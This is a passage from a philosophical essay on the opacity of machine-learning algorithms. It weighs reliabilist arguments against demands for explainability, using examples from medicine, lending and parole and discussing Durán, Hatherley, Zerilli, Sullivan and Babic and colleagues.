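A reliabilist can reply that reliabilism never treated an algorithm's past record as the only evidence. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", and he accepts that some systems are reliable only locally. He thinks this may explain why IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States but then had trouble in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. (This doesn't prove that the outputs were wrong,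 since doctors also make mistakes.) *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly describes reliability as giving a person "defeasible reasons" to use an output, which new information can override. Learning that the inputs have changed could override them.

This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to know which range of cases is appropriate. For slow-add2, the argument about the constant total covers every case. A climate scientist can at least argue that the laws of physics will still hold in a warmer world. A bank that uses a network trained on last year's applicants usually has no comparable reason to expect the network to work in a recession. The bank needs a theory about lending, some knowledge of the network's function, or a new set of trials.

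Engineers often deal with dataset shift by retraining the algorithm on newer data, but this creates a different function. The 3,000 trials are then evidence about an algorithm that the hospital no longer uses. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. She can't assume that the later diagnosis is better, because adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. Hatherley calls her inability to understand what changed, or why, *update opacity*. He cites research from 2019 in which updates disrupted people's expectations about a system, and the joint performance of people and system dropped sharply until the people adjusted.

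Few users could repeat such tests. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that computational reliabilism can guide action only if people have their own reasons to consider a process reliable, and that institutions typically have to divide the work of providing those reasons. A loan officer, for instance, might rely on colleagues who monitor the algorithm, but she needs some reason to think they do so properly.

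### Are human minds any easier to see into?

Some writers on AI and law argue that opacity isn't a genuine problem, because human minds are even more opaque. Psychological research suggests that many decisions come from unconscious processes, and that people often construct reasons for them afterwards. We know that a learning algorithm searches for patterns in its data, even if we don't know which patterns it found. But scientists are still trying to work out how a judge's mind searches for patterns when sentencing a repeat offender.

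On this view, three other problems make people uneasy about algorithms:

- *Strangeness.* We understand other people in terms of what they believe and want, and algorithms don't seem to fit this scheme.
- *Unpredictability.* We use algorithms to find things we would have missed, but we dislike surprising answers.
- *Justification.* We tend to think that a good decision must come from good reasoning. If it is enough that someone can defend a decision afterwards, an algorithm's decisions can be justified too.

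The conclusion is that the law shouldn't demand more explanation from algorithms than from people, at least when the algorithms perform no worse. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues made the related charge that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. People accept a judge's explanation in terms of her beliefs and aims without asking her to describe the activity of her neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should be enough for algorithms.

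The comparison with judges is partly fair, because nobody knows a judge's input-output function either, and an algorithm is much easier to experiment on. A researcher can give it the same case 3,000 times with one detail changed, whereas a judge would remember the earlier cases and soon guess what the researcher was testing. But someone who knows that an algorithm searches for patterns knows how it learns, not what it does with each input, so this knowledge wouldn't help an applicant predict her own result.

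One reply to the charge of a double standard is that if judges are opaque too, perhaps we should worry about both. Legal systems already act on this worry when they require judges to give reasons and let people appeal. Another reply is that people can question each other. Hatherley points out that a doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask about their reasoning, but can't ask a medical network. This reply is weaker than it looks, because people's answers may be rationalisations, and a language model can also give reasons when asked, though they may not match its calculations.

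A better reply is that a good record is stronger evidence of how a person will handle untested inputs than of how a neural network will. We have long experience of how people behave in unfamiliar situations, and we share many of their reactions. A radiologist may miss a tumour because she is tired, but she won't change her diagnosis because of pixel changes too small for anyone to notice, whereas such changes can mislead a network. This claim could turn out to be wrong for some networks, and human judgement also has failures that surprised the people who discovered them.

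The number of decisions also matters. One judge's odd prejudice affects only the people who appear in her court, but if every court in a country uses the same algorithm, an odd entry in its function affects people across the country, and no other court will decide differently and draw attention to it. So even if a judge and an algorithm were equally opaque, there would be a reason to examine the algorithm more carefully.

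### When reliability might not be enough

According to the *Explainability Thesis*, decision-makers often have a duty to avoid black boxes. The thesis is interesting mainly for reliable black boxes, since everybody agrees that people should avoid unreliable ones. Supporters of transparency worry that people cannot hold a decision-maker to account if they cannot find out why a decision went wrong. They also argue that opacity makes it harder to assess an algorithm's risks beforehand and to notice bias.

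Whether this duty to avoid black boxes would reduce accuracy depends on the alternatives. If a short, readable rule predicts repayment as well as a network does, the bank loses no accuracy by using the rule. Babic and colleagues support simple models where they work, but think nobody may be able to find one that works for images, text or medical records. In medicine, the duty might then lead to more wrong diagnoses.

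Sullivan takes a position between these two, tying the amount of transparency we need to the harm a mistake would do. If a website recommends a news article because "users like you" enjoyed it, most readers need no further explanation. If it recommends a doctor, the user needs to be able to answer more questions about what the function would have returned for other inputs.

The stakes can also differ between two users of the same system. Sullivan imagines Zoe, who urgently needs a flat and knows that housing websites may discriminate, and Thijs, who has plenty of time and no reason to fear discrimination. Both see listings chosen for "users like you". Sullivan says Zoe has to know more about what makes a user similar to her before she understands why she sees these listings. But Zoe and Thijs have received the same explanation and may know the same facts, so it seems more natural to say they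 understand the recommendations equally well and Zoe has more reason to want to know more. Either view would lead to the same practical advice for the website.

The 3,000-trial calculation supports Sullivan's general point, because tests alone become inadequate as the stakes rise. A failure rate of 0.1% is tolerable for news recommendations. But if we could accept only one failure in a billion, we would need about three billion trials without a failure, all resembling the cases in which we planned to use the algorithm. This is impractical for most algorithms, so we need a proof or some other knowledge of the function.

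Sullivan also argues that whether we can justifiably rely on an algorithm depends on the area of life in which it is used. She compares COMPAS with an imaginary medical program that uses people's postcodes to predict cancer. The medical program might be right because a neighbourhood was built on a toxic waste site, while COMPAS might be right because police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods. A doctor can reasonably offer a patient extra tests because of where she lives. A prisoner who is refused parole because of where he lives can object that the decision should depend on what he is likely to do, not on his neighbours. He could make this objection even if the prediction was accurate and he knew the program's whole function.

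### Justification before explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by an algorithm need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John donates blood to get a free and convenient test for an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

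Courts already use this distinction. An American appeal judge normally reviews the reasons the trial judge gave, and doesn't try to find out what really went on in the trial judge's mind. Babic and colleagues want us to treat algorithms similarly. Suppose an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney. The patient is owed an account of why the order is fair, in terms of medical need, the chance of success and the rule that race must not count. A description of the calculation wouldn't provide that. Babic and colleagues conclude that we can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

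They also argue that understanding an algorithm isn't enough for trust. A simple, transparent algorithm might manage the queue fairly, except that it disadvantages patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less.

This example shows that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, but also why people need to know the function. A hospital that didn't know about the red cars would go on trusting an algorithm it couldn't justify. It could compare the results by age, race and medical need without noticing the problem, because few patients drive red sports cars and nobody would think to check. To justify what an algorithm does, we have to know what it does, at least in the respects that matter morally.

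Babic and colleagues could answer that we can justify the general process and the overall pattern of results. They give the example of a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital fails to recognise how sick the Black patients are. The hospital can investigate this without knowing the whole function. But it can investigate only the patterns it thinks to look for, and its conclusions depend on its sample as much as the tester's depend on the 3,000 trials.

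### Where do the two sides really disagree?

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can check, such as whether a readable model performs as well as a network on a given task, whether doctors or networks cope better with new kinds of patients, and whether an algorithm's failures are concentrated in one group. Someone who thinks networks almost always outperform simple rules will expect a greater loss of performance from accepting the Explainability Thesis than someone who thinks they rarely do.

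Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a network misdiagnoses 20 patients in 1,000 and a readable rule misdiagnoses 30, and everyone expects these figures to hold. Choosing the rule means accepting ten more mistakes in order to give each patient an explanation, and no experiment could show whether that is worthwhile. Many people who would choose the network in a hospital would choose the rule in a parole hearing, because they think a prisoner is owed reasons he can dispute. Babic and colleagues believe that giving people a justification can be a way of respecting them, even if it doesn't change the decision.

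Durán and defenders of transparency disagree partly about what makes a belief justified. Durán thinks evidence from outside the algorithm can be enough, while his opponents want reasons that come from its inner workings. They could still disagree about this even if they agreed about every test result and every moral question.
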